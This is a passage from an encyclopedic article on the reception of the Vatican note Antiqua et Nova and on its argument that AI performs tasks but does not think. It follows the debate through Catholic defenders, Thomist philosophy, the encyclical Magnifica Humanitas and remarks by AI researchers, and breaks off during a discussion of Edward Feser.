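# How theologians, philosophers and AI researchers received the Vatican note Antiqua et Nova

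## What the note says about human and artificial intelligence

*Antiqua et nova* (2025) is a note on how artificial intelligence relates to human intelligence, issued by two Vatican departments, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education. It holds that AI performs tasks but does not think, and that human intelligence belongs to a whole person who has a body, lives among other people and seeks the truth. Theologians, philosophers and AI researchers have argued over that claim since. Pope Leo XIV later addressed the human person and AI in a separate, weightier document, the encyclical (papal letter) *Magnifica Humanitas*, which he signed on 15 May 2026 and published ten days later.

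### Publication and structure

Pope Francis approved the note on 14 January 2025. The dicasteries released it on 28 January, the feast of Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian whose account of the mind supplies much of the argument. By then, popes and Vatican bodies had followed the technology for more than forty years, according to Catholic News Service's *Morality of AI depends on human choices, Vatican says in new document*. The heads of the two dicasteries, Cardinals Víctor Manuel Fernández and José Tolentino de Mendonça, signed the note along with their secretaries. They address it first to those who pass on the faith, "parents, teachers, pastors, and bishops", and then to anyone who thinks technology should serve the human person (paragraph 5). Notes from the doctrinal office have often corrected errors, but this one has a different purpose, as the commentator in *AI and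 the Vatican* points out.

The English version of the Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* has 117 numbered paragraphs and 215 footnotes. It begins with an introduction (1–6), a short account of what AI researchers mean by "intelligence" (7–12), and a longer account of human intelligence in philosophy and theology, which ends with the limits of AI (13–35). The dicasteries then discuss ethics (36–48), apply it to society, relationships, work, health care, education, misinformation, privacy, the environment, war and religion (49–107), and conclude (108–117). Nearly all of the argument about intelligence is in the first 35 paragraphs. The press office's bulletin presents the Italian as the text and the English as a translation, and the two differ at several points that matter to the argument.

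### Intelligence as performance

Antiqua et Nova starts with the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of AI, which refers only to behaviour. For a summer workshop he organised at Dartmouth in 1956, McCarthy described the problem as getting a machine to act in ways that people would call "intelligent if a human were so behaving" (7). According to the note, present systems mostly draw statistical inferences from large bodies of data, and each handles a limited range of tasks, some of them better than people do (8–9). Many researchers hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system that could do anything the human mind can.

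The dicasteries say these hopes assume that the word "intelligence" means the same thing for a person and a machine (10), and they reject that assumption. They hold that human intelligence is a faculty of the whole person, whereas in AI research intelligence is "understood functionally", meaning that a system is intelligent if it performs the tasks people use intelligence to perform, however it does so. The English version states that the common usage misses the full scope of the concept, while the Vatican original says only that it does not *seem* to reflect that scope.

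Antiqua et Nova uses the Turing test as its example. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a questioner exchange typed messages with a person and a machine, and that the machine should pass if the questioner could not tell it from the person. Paragraph 11 combines two objections to this test. The first is that it covers too little, since "behavior" here means specific intellectual tasks and leaves out abstraction, emotion, creativity and any aesthetic, moral or religious sense. The second is that it rates answers "regardless of how those responses are generated". The first objection is weaker, because Turing's questioner may raise any subject, including a sonnet or a quarrel between friends, and a tester who found the range too narrow could widen it. A wider range would not resolve the second objection, because a test of this kind still measures only the answers.

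Footnote 10 shows that the deeper objection is about origins. In it, the Vatican departments say that functionalism reduces the mind to its functions and assumes that physics or mathematics could fully quantify them. They add that even an AGI that appeared truly intelligent "would still remain functional in nature". On this view, no performance, however good, would settle whether a machine is truly intelligent. Progress in AI therefore cannot refute the note's claim, but the case for that claim also cannot rest on a list of things machines fail to do.

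The note then makes its central claim, that AI, however advanced, has the capacity "to perform tasks, but not the ability to think" (12). Footnote 12 allows a machine to be described as thinking if this means "calculative thinking rather than critical thinking", and as logical if this means computational logic. The footnote's English and Italian versions then describe human thought differently. The English calls it a creative process that "eludes programming and transcends constraints", while the Vatican's Italian calls it a creative process able to go beyond the data it starts from. The English wording rules out in advance that any program could capture thought, whereas the Italian describes an ability, so one could at least ask whether a given system has it.

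Antiqua et Nova takes care over the word "intelligence" because of a concern, raised in paragraph 12, that the definition people adopt will affect how they see their own thinking. Footnote 13 cites the German philosopher Martin Heidegger on the related idea that language shapes understanding.

### Intellectus and ratio

The dicasteries replace the functional account with two Latin terms from Aquinas, which an everyday example can help explain. A ten-year-old girl gets on a seesaw opposite her father. He sits at the far end, and she goes up and stays up. As he shuffles towards the middle, at some point she feels herself begin to sink. After a few goes, she understands that how far out people sit matters as well as how heavy they are.

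That moment of understanding is *intellectus*, which *Antiqua et Nova* describes as an "intuitive grasp of the truth" that comes before argument and supports it (14). She then uses *ratio*, reasoning in steps to a judgement about where her father should sit. He weighs 90 kilograms and she weighs 30, so he should sit a third as far from the pivot as she does. She is a metre and a half out, so he should be half a metre out. Each step depends on what she had already seen.

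What she has seen applies beyond this plank and this father to crowbars and door handles, including ones she will never touch. Abstraction is this move from perceiving particular things to understanding something universal. Aquinas uses the example of a stone in *Summa Theologiae*, his textbook of theology. A man may have many different sense images of a stone, but his intellect draws one concept from them all, and by it he understands what a stone is. *Antiqua et Nova* mentions abstraction only briefly, as what sets human knowledge apart from that of animals (13). Footnote 16 connects it to the biblical teaching that God made human beings in his image, through Augustine, who wrote some eight centuries before Aquinas and placed that image in reason. The note leaves the details of how abstraction works, and whether any bodily organ could do it, to the Thomists, the philosophers and theologians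 who work from Aquinas.

Aquinas argues that reason and intellect are a single power, not separate faculties for calculation and insight. In the New Advent translation, he writes that reasoning stands to understanding "as movement is to rest, or acquisition to possession". When we reason, we start from things we understand directly, which he calls first principles, and return to them to check what we have found. The girl could not begin her sum unless she already accepted some things as obvious, such as that her end of the plank cannot be both up and down at once.

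The sentence in paragraph 14 that names the two modes comes from an article by Aquinas on a narrower topic, *Whether reason should be reckoned a part of prudence*, where he explains why one power has two names. A few lines earlier, in a passage the dicasteries do not quote, he says that people need step-by-step reasoning because of "a defect in the intellect", while God and the angels see the truth at once and do without it. So in this scheme the stepwise work at which computers excel is the lesser part of intelligence, which a limited mind needs because it cannot see everything at once. If one power does both, nothing could have *ratio* in the full sense without *intellectus*. That would explain why the dicasteries grant only that AI can "simulate aspects of human reasoning" (32), though they never say so explicitly.

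Footnote 18 also cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* as a modern echo of "elements" of the old distinction. The parallel is loose, because Kahneman's fast thinking is often wrong, while *intellectus* is by definition a grasp of what is true.

In paragraph 15, *Antiqua et Nova* quotes an earlier Vatican declaration, *Dignitas infinita* (2024), and takes "rational" in a broader sense that covers all the capacities of a person, including "willing, loving, choosing, and desiring" as well as knowing, and the bodily functions related to these. Most psychologists would not count love as part of intelligence. Under the broader sense, one can deny that AI has intelligence because it cannot love, without showing anything about whether it can reason.

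### One nature, body and soul

Antiqua et Nova describes the whole person as material and spiritual at once. Spirit and matter, it says, "are not two natures united, but rather their union forms a single nature" (16). It rejects the idea, held by many people, religious or not, that the soul is an inner core that does the thinking and the body is its shell.

The reasoning behind this comes from the article by Aquinas cited in footnote 19. He calls the soul the *form* of the body, meaning what makes this matter a living human being. It is the source of growth, sensation and movement as well as understanding. Aquinas argues from experience that the same person is aware of both understanding and sensing. Since nobody can sense without a body, he concludes that the body is part of the person. For example, the same girl understands the seesaw and feels her stomach drop. Aquinas also considers the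 view that the intellect merely moves the body, as a carpenter moves a saw. He replies that Socrates could then be said to understand only in the way a saw is said to cut, as an instrument of something else.

The footnotes to these paragraphs add Church authorities to the philosophy, citing the Catechism, the Second Vatican Council and the Pontifical Biblical Commission, which found that Scripture generally treats a human being as "unthinkable outside of" the body. None of them cites work in psychology or robotics on how bodies contribute to thought. The earlier footnote 9 connects the body with human dignity. In it, the dicasteries criticise two groups for treating the body as an obstacle: transhumanists, who want to overcome biological limits, and posthumanists, who expect technology to alter human identity altogether.

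Paragraph 17 says that the person also transcends the material world through the soul, to which the intellect and free will belong. Aquinas is blunter, calling the intellect a power "in which corporeal matter has no share whatever". For him, understanding, unlike sight, has no bodily organ, but the body supplies the sense images from which the intellect abstracts. This is why paragraph 17 says, carefully, that the spirit does not exercise its "normal mode of knowledge" without the body. Footnote 28 supports this with Aquinas's statement that existence apart from the body does not accord with the soul's nature.

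The word "normal" matters because Aquinas holds that the soul survives death and that angels understand without bodies. Within his thought, then, a thing without a body lacks human intelligence, but it does not follow that it cannot think.

### Other people and the truth

*Antiqua et Nova* says, "We learn with others, and we learn through others" (18). It bases this on the Christian doctrine of God as three persons whose life consists in giving themselves to one another (19), and on the command to love one's neighbour (20). Anyone might agree that people learn with and through others, but only a believer will accept this theological basis for it.

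Antiqua et Nova holds that the desire to ask why belongs to human nature. This desire leads people beyond what they sense and what is useful to them (21), and ultimately towards God (23). The note sees it above all in two "distinctly human" capacities, creativity and semantic understanding, which is the grasp of what a message means (22). According to footnote 40, people take in a message through its material form, such as computer code, but also go beyond that form. Both capacities depend for their full realisation on "a personal subjectivity", meaning someone for whom the message means something.

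This footnote is the closest the dicasteries come to arguing directly that a chatbot does not understand what it prints. A reader can easily complete the argument by adding that the program handles the form of the message, but nobody is there to understand its meaning. The dicasteries do not draw that conclusion in the footnote, and they do not argue that a machine could never be a subject.

By paragraph 29, the note's account of intelligence includes a craftsman's ability to see the shape hidden in raw material, a friend's sense of the right word to say (27), the ability to savour what is true and beautiful (28), and contemplation without a practical aim. For believers, it also includes growing in their understanding of what God has revealed.

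### What AI lacks

The dicasteries contrast this picture with current AI, whose achievements they praise. They say it excels at combining data from different fields and modelling complex systems (30). But they argue that it can only perform tasks, pursue goals or make decisions on the basis of quantitative data and computational logic, and so remains "fundamentally confined to a logical-mathematical framework" (31). It has no body and no personal history in which sensations, feelings and dealings with other people have formed it, and the Vatican original adds that it lacks the capacity to evolve in this way. It also lacks "the openness of the human heart to truth and goodness" (33). According to the note, no device that works solely with data can match what people learn from an illness, an embrace of reconciliation or a sunset.

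In the seesaw example, a language model could state the law of the lever and calculate the half metre faster than the girl. In the dicasteries' terms, it would be drawing on what many people had written about levers and seesaws, without ever having used a seesaw itself.

*Antiqua et Nova* describes AI's limits sometimes as current and sometimes as permanent. It compares human intelligence with "current AI systems" (30) and says that AI "cannot currently replicate" moral discernment or authentic relationships (32), but it also calls AI's limits "inherent" (31) and extends them to any future AGI (footnote 10). The most natural way to reconcile these passages is to take the list of missing abilities as provisional and the difference in kind as fixed. The note gives readers little with which to check whether its description fits the systems people now use. Paragraphs 31 and 33 have no footnotes,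 and the only one to paragraph 32 refers to Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment, *Laudato si'*. The technical sources in the earlier account of AI (7–12) are McCarthy's 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop and Turing's 1950 article.

The note also gives a moral reason for resisting the comparison, which is that it can lead people to value one another by the work they can do (34). The footnotes cite earlier papal and doctrinal texts that ground human rights in dignity rather than output. The note concludes that using the word "intelligence" for AI "can prove misleading", a phrase Pope Francis used in January 2024, and that people should see AI not as "an artificial form of human intelligence but as a product of it" (35).

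The versions differ most here. The Vatican's Italian text says that the word "intelligence" *is* misleading and that AI is not an artificial form "of intelligence", without the qualifier "human". The English leaves open that AI might be intelligent in some way of its own. The Italian is much harder to read that way, although "intelligence" may still be shorthand there for the human kind described in the preceding paragraphs. The dicasteries are not asking anyone to rename AI, since footnote 70 keeps "artificial intelligence" as a technical term for the technology.

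### The argument in premises

The dicasteries never set their argument out formally. A reconstruction might run like this, with the kind of each premise marked:

1. AI researchers call a system intelligent when it performs tasks that take intelligence in people, whatever produces the performance (7–11). Empirical, since it concerns how a profession uses a word.
2. Thinking is more than producing right answers. It includes a grasp of truth that comes before reasoning and supports it (12–14). Philosophical.
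3. A human being is one nature, body and soul, and normally comes to know things through the body (16–17). Philosophical in Aquinas's argument, theological in the Church authorities that the footnotes cite.
4. People develop their intelligence over a lifetime, through bodily experience and with other people (18, 31). Empirical.
5. God made human beings in his image and gave them intelligence so that they could know the truth, care for creation and share his life (1, 19–25, 29). Theological.
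6. AI systems compute over data, and have neither a body nor a personal history (30–33). Empirical.
7. Nothing that only computes over data can grasp truth or be open to goodness (31, 33, footnotes 10 and 40). Philosophical.

Conclusion: AI performs tasks but does not think, and is a product of human intelligence and not a form of it (12, 35).

The note's conclusion that AI does not think depends less on its theological premise than one might expect from a Vatican document. The premise explains what intelligence is for and why the difference between human and artificial intelligence matters. But an atheist could reach the same conclusion without it, and a devout Catholic could accept the premise and still doubt the conclusion. The claims about the body and about growing up support the narrower conclusion that AI does not have *human* intelligence, which a defender of machine intelligence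 can accept.

The dicasteries still need premise 7, that mere computing can never amount to a grasp of truth, to conclude that AI "does not think", and they argue for this premise least. Their examples of an illness, an embrace and a sunset show how much people gain from living, but not that a system without such experiences understands nothing. The note's sources contain material for two different arguments for the premise. The first is that understanding grows out of a living body's dealings with the world, and records of other people's dealings are no substitute. The second starts from Aquinas's claim that matter has no share in the intellect, so no arrangement of matter could understand by its own power. The first argument might allow a machine with a body and a history of its own to understand, whereas the second rules this out and applies to brain tissue as much as to silicon.

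## Catholic defenders of the note's embodied account

Catholic writers began defending *Antiqua et nova* within a fortnight of its release, and most of them argued from human embodiment. They argue that people come to understand the world by living in it, and that a program that has only processed data lacks that kind of understanding. They say little about Aquinas's harder claim that matter has no share in the intellect. Some also try to give a fuller reason than the dicasteries did for thinking that computing alone can never amount to a grasp of truth.

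Andrea Tornielli, the editorial director of the Vatican's communications department, published an early defence, *AI: A tool that cannot replace the richness of humanity*, in the Vatican newspaper *L'Osservatore Romano* on 7 February 2025. Most of it restates the note, but where the note only implies that a chatbot does not understand what it prints, Tornielli says outright that AI has no "semantic understanding of reality", because it stays within logic and mathematics. He does not explain why this would prevent it from understanding what its symbols are about.

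### Performance as the wrong measure

Word on Fire's *'Antiqua et Nova' on Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a commentary from the American Catholic media organisation, argues that people use the word "intelligence" for two different things. Those who confuse them may credit AI with everything the human intellect does, or they may shrink the intellect to "merely a biological computer". If a program wrote a better history essay than most students, for example, some people would conclude that the program understands history, and others that the students were never doing anything more than the program does.

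Popes worried about this kind of reductive thinking long before chatbots existed. Thomas Banchoff, who directs a centre on religion and world affairs at Georgetown University, traces the history in Commonweal, an American Catholic magazine. In his Christmas address of 1953, Pius XII criticised a "technological spirit" that treats as real only what formulas and calculations of usefulness can express. Banchoff thinks the note is a good answer to the materialism behind much of today's speculation about AGI.

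In *AI and the Vatican*, the theologian Giuseppe Tanzella-Nitti compares AI to a high-speed train, which moves people much faster than their legs can but still needs somebody to decide where it should go and which cities it should connect. He argues that AI can likewise beat people at one task after another without making human intelligence obsolete, because the two differ in substance and not in degree. The comparison works well to show that people must choose the purposes AI serves. It works less well to show that AI lacks understanding, since a taxi driver also goes where the passenger says and still understands the road.

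The National Catholic Register's *Ancient and New Wisdom on AI, One Year After 'Antiqua et Nova'* (2026) traces the dispute back to Julien de La Mettrie, an eighteenth-century French philosopher who held that a human being is no different from a machine. It also cites Turing's 1950 prediction that by the end of the century a questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling computer from person after five minutes, and the Dartmouth workshop's premise that researchers could, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The essay grants that current systems do more than follow fixed rules and can find their own ways of solving a problem, but argues that such advances only make human dignity stand out more clearly.

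A more capable model would not weaken a defence of this kind. But its proponents need some other way to distinguish thinking from mere performance, since people judge one another's minds largely by what they say and do. The essayist briefly relies on the Canadian psychiatrist Ralph Lewis, who says that current AI cannot keep adapting to new information and integrating it with what it has already learned. This objection also concerns performance, and it would not apply to a system that learned continually.

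### Thoughts that are about something

Dariusz Kowalczyk (2025), a Jesuit at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome, offers a different test in *Humans and AI*, an article in a Polish journal of Catholic social thought. He separates human from artificial intelligence by *intentionality*, the philosophers' word for the way a mind is directed at something. For example, a belief is always about something, and a fear is of something.

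Kowalczyk places current AI at level zero on a scale of intentionality. At that level, a machine or simple organism behaves as if it wanted things but has no mental states. A creature with first-order intentionality wants to eat, and one with second-order intentionality knows that someone else wants to eat. Some accounts extend the scale to a seventh order. Kowalczyk says AI may choose its own means, but people supply its goals and read desires into its behavior.

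He draws on the theologian Paolo Benanti, who points out that a computer stores the Italian word *amore*, "love", as 40 bits, eight for each letter. In a person, the same word stirs memories, intentions and feelings. Benanti uses two Greek terms for the difference. *Mêtis* is practical cunning like that of Odysseus, and *noûs* is the contemplative mind that sees the meaning and purpose of the whole. He thinks people have both and AI has only *mêtis*. But the 40 bits don't show that a computer fails to grasp what the word means. On paper "love" is a few strokes of ink, and in the brain it is a pattern of electrical activity. Descriptions at that level always leave out meaning, so they can't show which systems grasp it.

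Kowalczyk's scale also puts many animals on the same side of the line as people, because they have first-order intentionality, as a dog does when it waits for its dinner. Intentionality therefore separates creatures that have minds from machines, but it does not distinguish human intelligence from that of animals. For that, he turns to other things, including abstract thought, self-reflection, language and culture.

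Kowalczyk is also more cautious than the dicasteries, who extend their denial to any future AGI. The American philosopher John Searle argued that computers lack intentionality because they lack the physical properties of a brain. Kowalczyk reports that the philosopher Salvino Biolo noticed that this argument still allows for building a machine with those properties. Kowalczyk answers that nobody can currently show that machines will eventually have intentionality, and he calls the debate open.

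### A body with a history

The defenders' main argument is roughly that thinking depends on having a body. If a dog can think about its dinner and a chatbot cannot, an obvious explanation is that the dog has a body that needs feeding. Tanzella-Nitti, expanding on paragraph 31, says that bodily and social experience shapes both the brain and the intelligence, in circumstances that never repeat. Tornielli adds that our relationships pass through an "irreplaceable corporeality".

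In the seesaw example, the girl knows what "heavy" means partly because her father's weight held her up in the air and her stomach dropped when he moved. If she writes about it afterwards, she will leave out most of that because she will assume her readers have bodies too. A language model learns from accounts like hers, so a defender can say that it has the words and the connections between them but lacks the experience that gave the words their meaning.

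The argument moves from how people come to understand to what understanding is, but the way people acquire an ability need not be part of the ability. A child may learn to count on her fingers and later count without them. To exclude AI, a defender has to show that bodily experience remains part of understanding and is not simply how people acquire it, which is partly a question for research on how people and machines learn. The appeal to unrepeatable circumstances is weaker still, because no two people have the same history, yet they understand the same law of the lever.

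The defenders' reasons have different implications for robots. If what matters is a history of sensing, acting and dealing with others, a robot that spent years among people might begin to qualify. Banchoff rules this out because, he says, the union of spirit and matter in a human being differs in kind from the fusion of software and hardware in even the most advanced robot. But since the robot also has a body, his argument depends on the human spirit.

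Banchoff supports his view with an argument about the burden of proof. He calls it "an article of faith" that the brain's physical operations produce intelligence by themselves, and says the same of the belief that faster and larger computers might become conscious. He holds that the Christian view is compatible with the best scientific evidence. But he concedes that the gulf between human and machine intelligence might close if researchers ever explained consciousness and free will in material terms and reproduced them in machines.

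That is a fair reply to anyone who says science has already settled the matter, but it doesn't establish the note's own claim. If neither side can prove its view of the mind, the natural conclusion is that nobody yet knows whether a machine could think, yet the dicasteries say flatly that it cannot. Banchoff also goes further than his argument allows when he writes that the two kinds of intelligence are "bound to remain qualitatively different".

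### Empathy and the whole person

Antiqua et Nova is clearest about the body's role in paragraph 61, where it says that no AI application can feel empathy, because emotions involve the whole person and that person's relation to the world, with the body at the centre. It adds that empathy includes grasping what another person's silence means.

A nurse might sit with a man who has just heard bad news and says nothing for a while. She knows what fear is like, her own chest tightens, and she guesses that he doesn't want to talk yet. A program might choose the same moment to speak and the same words, but on the note's account it would share nothing with him, because it has never had anything to fear. The National Catholic Register essayist adds that a genuine relationship also requires wanting the other person's good. A program could predict the man's feelings perfectly without wishing him well.

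Banchoff otherwise supports the note but doubts that its claim that AI can simulate empathy but not replicate it will always hold. He says the claim "seems true now", but nobody can be sure it will stay true. He expects AI agents to read people's messages, purchases and movements, get better at responding to emotion, and look more and more like caring persons. If built into lifelike robots, they might become companions or even trusted friends to people who already treat their pets as human.

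These points all concern how convincing the simulation will be. *Antiqua et Nova* already grants that AI can simulate empathy, and it says in paragraph 59 that people can no longer assume they know whether they are dealing with a machine. Even a perfect simulation would not affect the note's claim, unless one also applied the functional account to feeling and held that simulating empathy well enough *is* having it. Banchoff's practical complaint is stronger. He objects that the dicasteries foresee artificial companionship but are not alarmed by it, and he wants governments to regulate the psychological and social effects of such companionship, especially on the young.

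The defenders' argument from empathy is probably their most persuasive one to people outside the Church, because many people who would call a chess program intelligent would hesitate to say that it cares. The argument proves less about thinking, except to readers who accept the note's broad sense of "rational".

### Filipović's reservations

Alexander Filipović (2025), a professor of social ethics at the University of Vienna, approves of the note's picture of the human being but asks whether it is complete. In an essay for the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University, he praises the dicasteries for describing a person as at once spiritual, thinking, bodily and related to others. He says they avoid reducing people to their reason or treating them as isolated individuals.

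Filipović's main reservation is that people never meet the world with body and mind alone. They approach what is true and good through "technologies and other tools of knowledge", which the dicasteries overlook in their effort to separate the human from the technical. An astronomer knows the moons of Jupiter through a telescope, and the girl may need a pencil to work out where her father should sit. Filipović does not press the point hard, because he sees no hostility to technology in the note. The point also does not show that tools understand anything, since a pencil can help with a sum without understanding it. But it makes it harder to say where human understanding stops and equipment begins, especially for someone who now does much of her thinking with a chatbot open.

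Filipović then applies to machines the note's suggestion, in paragraphs 18–20, that people come to the truth through relationships. Dealings with machines may matter too, he argues, because they also change how people see themselves and the world. He accepts that relationships with machines differ in kind from those with people. He asks which of them help us towards the truth and how engineers should design them, and he says that ChatGPT is only the beginning. The dicasteries mostly treat AI as a tool or a false substitute for a person, but neither quite describes a program that a student argues with every evening.

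Filipović also finds the note's discussion of politics thin. In paragraph 53, the dicasteries worry about the power a few companies hold over AI, but they do not discuss global regulation or how AI could become a public good.

Technologists who welcomed the note tended to praise its ethics too. Paul Ford, an American writer and programmer, calls it a "well-written, deeply considered document" in Ftrain's *God Gets Involved*, and recommends it to people who love AI and people who hate it. He was struck by how rarely the secular world considers the whole picture. He writes that the technology industry wants humans out of the loop because automation makes money, while the Church wants them in it because that is how souls are saved. Ford quotes at length the passage that calls AI "a pale reflection of humanity", and remarks that the Vatican doesn't accept the big arguments that Sam Altman, the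 head of OpenAI, makes about AGI. He is reporting the Vatican's view there, and offers no opinion of his own on whether AI can think. He does endorse the note's reminder that AI exists to serve people.

### The encyclical beside the note

Kowalczyk ended his article by looking ahead to an encyclical from Leo XIV, which appeared on 25 May 2026. In a passage in the P2P Foundation's *Magnifica Humanitas*, the Jesuit writer Antonio Spadaro says that the note made a philosophical distinction between what machines do and what the human mind is, and that the encyclical gives this analysis the full weight of Catholic social teaching. Catholic Outlook's *Magnifica Humanitas* describes the same rise in authority. Neither account implies that every sentence of the note is now papal teaching, so it matters which of its claims Leo took up.

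Every row of the comparison table except the last comes from *The Pope's love letter to humanity at the dawn of AI*, a review of the encyclical in The Immanent Frame by Anna Su, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto. The last row comes from *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical* (2026), a speech Olah gave at the encyclical's presentation in the Vatican and published by Anthropic, his AI company.

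| Subject | *Antiqua et nova* | *Magnifica Humanitas*, as Su and Olah describe it |
|---|---|---|
| The human being | One nature, body and soul (16), who learns with and through others (18) | Repeated: people are embodied, relational and affective, and have a conscience |
| Bodily weakness | Illness appears as one example of an experience that teaches (33) | Expanded: human beauty arises from imperfection and frailty |
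| Imitation | AI simulates aspects of reasoning (32) but lacks a body, relationships and openness to truth (33) | Reworded: AI may imitate language, behaviour and analytical skill, but lacks a relational and spiritual perspective |
| Transhumanism and posthumanism | A criticism in footnote 9 | Moved: the point about imitation forms part of a reply to these movements |
| Efficiency | Comparing people with AI can lead us to value them by their work (34) | Repeated more broadly: society has made efficiency the ultimate measure of value |
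| How AI works | By quantitative data and computational logic (30–31) | Changed in tone: AI remains in important ways mysterious, even to those who train it |

Leo seems to have strengthened the note's case on the body. Once frailty is central, a defender can argue that understanding requires hardship, and that AI offers the results without undergoing it. Su hints at this when she writes that AI could simulate the output "without the corresponding cost". A person who has looked after a dying parent knows something about death that a fluent paragraph on grief does not contain, partly because she will die too.

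The point about imitation applies to fewer people in the encyclical than in the note. In the note, it is part of the case against the functional account, so it applies to any AI researcher who holds that account. In the encyclical, on Su's reading, it answers people who hope to improve on humanity or leave it behind. Su objects that AI will be "transformative enough" without them. She also reports a related criticism from the American political writer Yuval Levin, who thinks Leo defines AI too narrowly and dismissively, by what it is not, and so cannot fully reckon with how much it may change the world.

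Su would have liked a deeper reflection on what it means to be human. She asks, for instance, whether people are distinctive because they alone can have a loving relationship with their Creator. The dicasteries answer this in the note's theological paragraphs on the purpose of intelligence. The note may cover this subject more fully than the encyclical, though the encyclical has more authority.

The last row matters most for machine understanding. The dicasteries write as though they know how AI systems work, and they infer from this that such systems do not think. That inference is less secure if the people who train these systems do not fully understand them. This doesn't affect anyone who holds that no computation could ever amount to thought, but it should trouble a defender who relies on what engineers can already tell us about the machines.

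### Olah at the presentation

Olah, who leads a team that studies what happens inside AI models, spoke about the encyclical and did not mention the note. He told the audience that engineers design every part of an aeroplane, but that AI models "are grown" on a structure roughly modelled on the brain, from an enormous inheritance of human thought and speech. He compared this to bringing a fictional character to life. Much of this fits the note's description of AI as a product of human intelligence.

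He then described findings that fit it less easily. His team keeps finding structures inside models that mirror results from human neuroscience, evidence of introspection, and internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". He means that such a state does in the model something like what fear, for example, does in a person, whether or not the model feels anything. "I don't know what that means," he said, and asked the Church to help think it through.

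The dicasteries could reply, in the spirit of footnote 10, that a functional likeness is only functional, and Olah himself uses the word "functionally". But his findings differ from a good test score because his team studies how the machine produces its answers, which Antiqua et Nova faults the Turing test for ignoring (paragraph 11). Defenders who reject performance as evidence for that reason should therefore take an interest in the machine's internal workings, and could not dismiss the findings as more performance.

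The embodied argument provides a better reply. A model that learned from the words of millions of frightened people may well develop something that works like fear, because fear shaped those words, but the model has no body at risk. On this view, the states Olah described are traces of other people's feelings. This interpretation is reasonable but unproven, and his remarks do not show whether it is correct or whether something like feeling has begun to appear. Olah also has an interest in the subject as a founder of a company that sells these models, and he opened by warning that every leading AI laboratory, including his own, works under pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing.

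Replying to Olah in *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2026) thanked him for coming and accepted his invitation "to walk together, to listen and to speak". He called it a great sign of hope that people with differences could listen to one another.

### The address of 30 October 2026

Leo returned to the subject five months later, when he addressed AI scientists at a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the risks of AI. Participants included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute. According to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, Leo told them that the future of AI is not fixed, that machines are tools and not persons, and that people must never delegate certain decisions. He also asked them to direct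 the technology to the common good and called for institutions that can put known ethical principles into practice. The Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026) reported that he called this last task the "most urgent".

Tegmark praised the Vatican's "strong moral leadership" on AI (Catholic Culture, *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) went further in *Report from the Vatican*, fully endorsing all five points and calling himself a huge fan of the encyclical. Both men know the technology well, but they were supporting Leo's address and the Vatican's moral guidance, not the note's theory of intelligence.

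Leo's claim that machines are tools and not persons comes closest to that theory, but he gave a different reason for it. He said that granting AI systems rights or legal personhood, as some people propose, could obscure human responsibility and leave those who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity". The danger would be just as great if the machine understood everything it did, because its makers could still use it to avoid responsibility. The law already treats companies as persons without assuming that they think, so someone can oppose legal personhood for AI for Leo's reason without deciding whether AI understands anything.

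## Thomists who rest the case on an immaterial intellect

Thomists hold that no material thing, whether a chip, a robot or a brain, can grasp a universal, such as what a triangle is. So they don't have to worry about robots, as defenders who argue from the body do. If they are right, they can supply the premise *Antiqua et nova* most needs, which is also the one it argues for least: that nothing which only computes over data can grasp truth. But they have to defend a claim about the human mind that many philosophers reject.

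### From a chalk drawing to a concept

Suppose the girl from the seesaw is now in a geometry lesson where her teacher chalks a triangle on the board. On Aquinas's account, her knowledge begins with sensation. She sees white lines on a dark surface, forming this one triangle with sides of about 30, 40 and 50 centimetres and a square corner.

A person who has seen something can still picture it with her eyes shut. Aquinas calls the stored picture a *phantasm*. It belongs to the inner senses, and he counts four of them: a common sense that combines what we see, hear and touch; imagination; memory; and a power of sensing that something is useful or dangerous. All four work through bodily organs, and dogs have them too.

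So far everything is particular. The picture in her head has a rough size and a right angle, just as the drawing has. In abstraction, her intellect leaves out the chalk, the size and the place on the board. It also leaves out the right angle, since a triangle need not have one. It keeps only what makes the thing a triangle, which gives her the concept of a closed flat figure with three straight sides. The concept applies equally well to the drawing, a triangular road sign and a triangle that nobody will ever draw.

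A concept alone is neither true nor false. The girl makes a judgement when she joins concepts in a proposition, such as "the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees". She reasons when she goes from one judgement to another. For example, if she knows that the end of a roof is a triangle and that two of its angles are 40 degrees, she can conclude that the third is 100. This reasoning is *ratio*, and it is of no use to her unless she understands what a triangle is.

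Aquinas says that the intellect must keep turning back to phantasms, or mental images, both to learn something new and to use what it already knows. As evidence, he notes that frenzy, which he attributes to an injured organ of imagination, and lethargy, which impairs memory, both stop people from understanding things they understood before. A Thomist therefore expects that a brain injury can stop someone from understanding geometry they had already learned. Thomists and their opponents agree that human thought normally needs a working brain, but disagree about whether a working brain is enough.

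### Why the concept is not something in the brain

The American philosopher Edward Feser has probably done the most to apply this argument to computers. In *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (2013), he starts from the difference between concepts and mental images. Most people can picture five trees in a row, but nobody can picture exactly 5,000, even though anyone who can count understands the difference between 5,000 trees and 4,999. A thousand-sided figure looks just like a circle in the imagination, but a pupil who knows the definitions will never confuse the two.

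He then applies the point to the brain. If a scanner showed that some of the girl's neurons fired in a triangular pattern whenever she thought about triangles, the pattern would be another triangle, with its own size, position and slightly crooked sides. Like the chalk drawing, it could not be the concept.

Few neuroscientists expect to find pictures of triangles in the brain. A materialist will say that the brain represents triangles more as a word does. The written word "triangle" is a particular ink mark, yet it applies to every triangle. Feser answers that it does so only because people use it that way, and that the same mark could have stood for anything. A materialist therefore needs some physical fact to connect the brain's code to triangles. The usual candidate is causation, so that a pattern of neural firing means *triangle* if triangles typically cause it.

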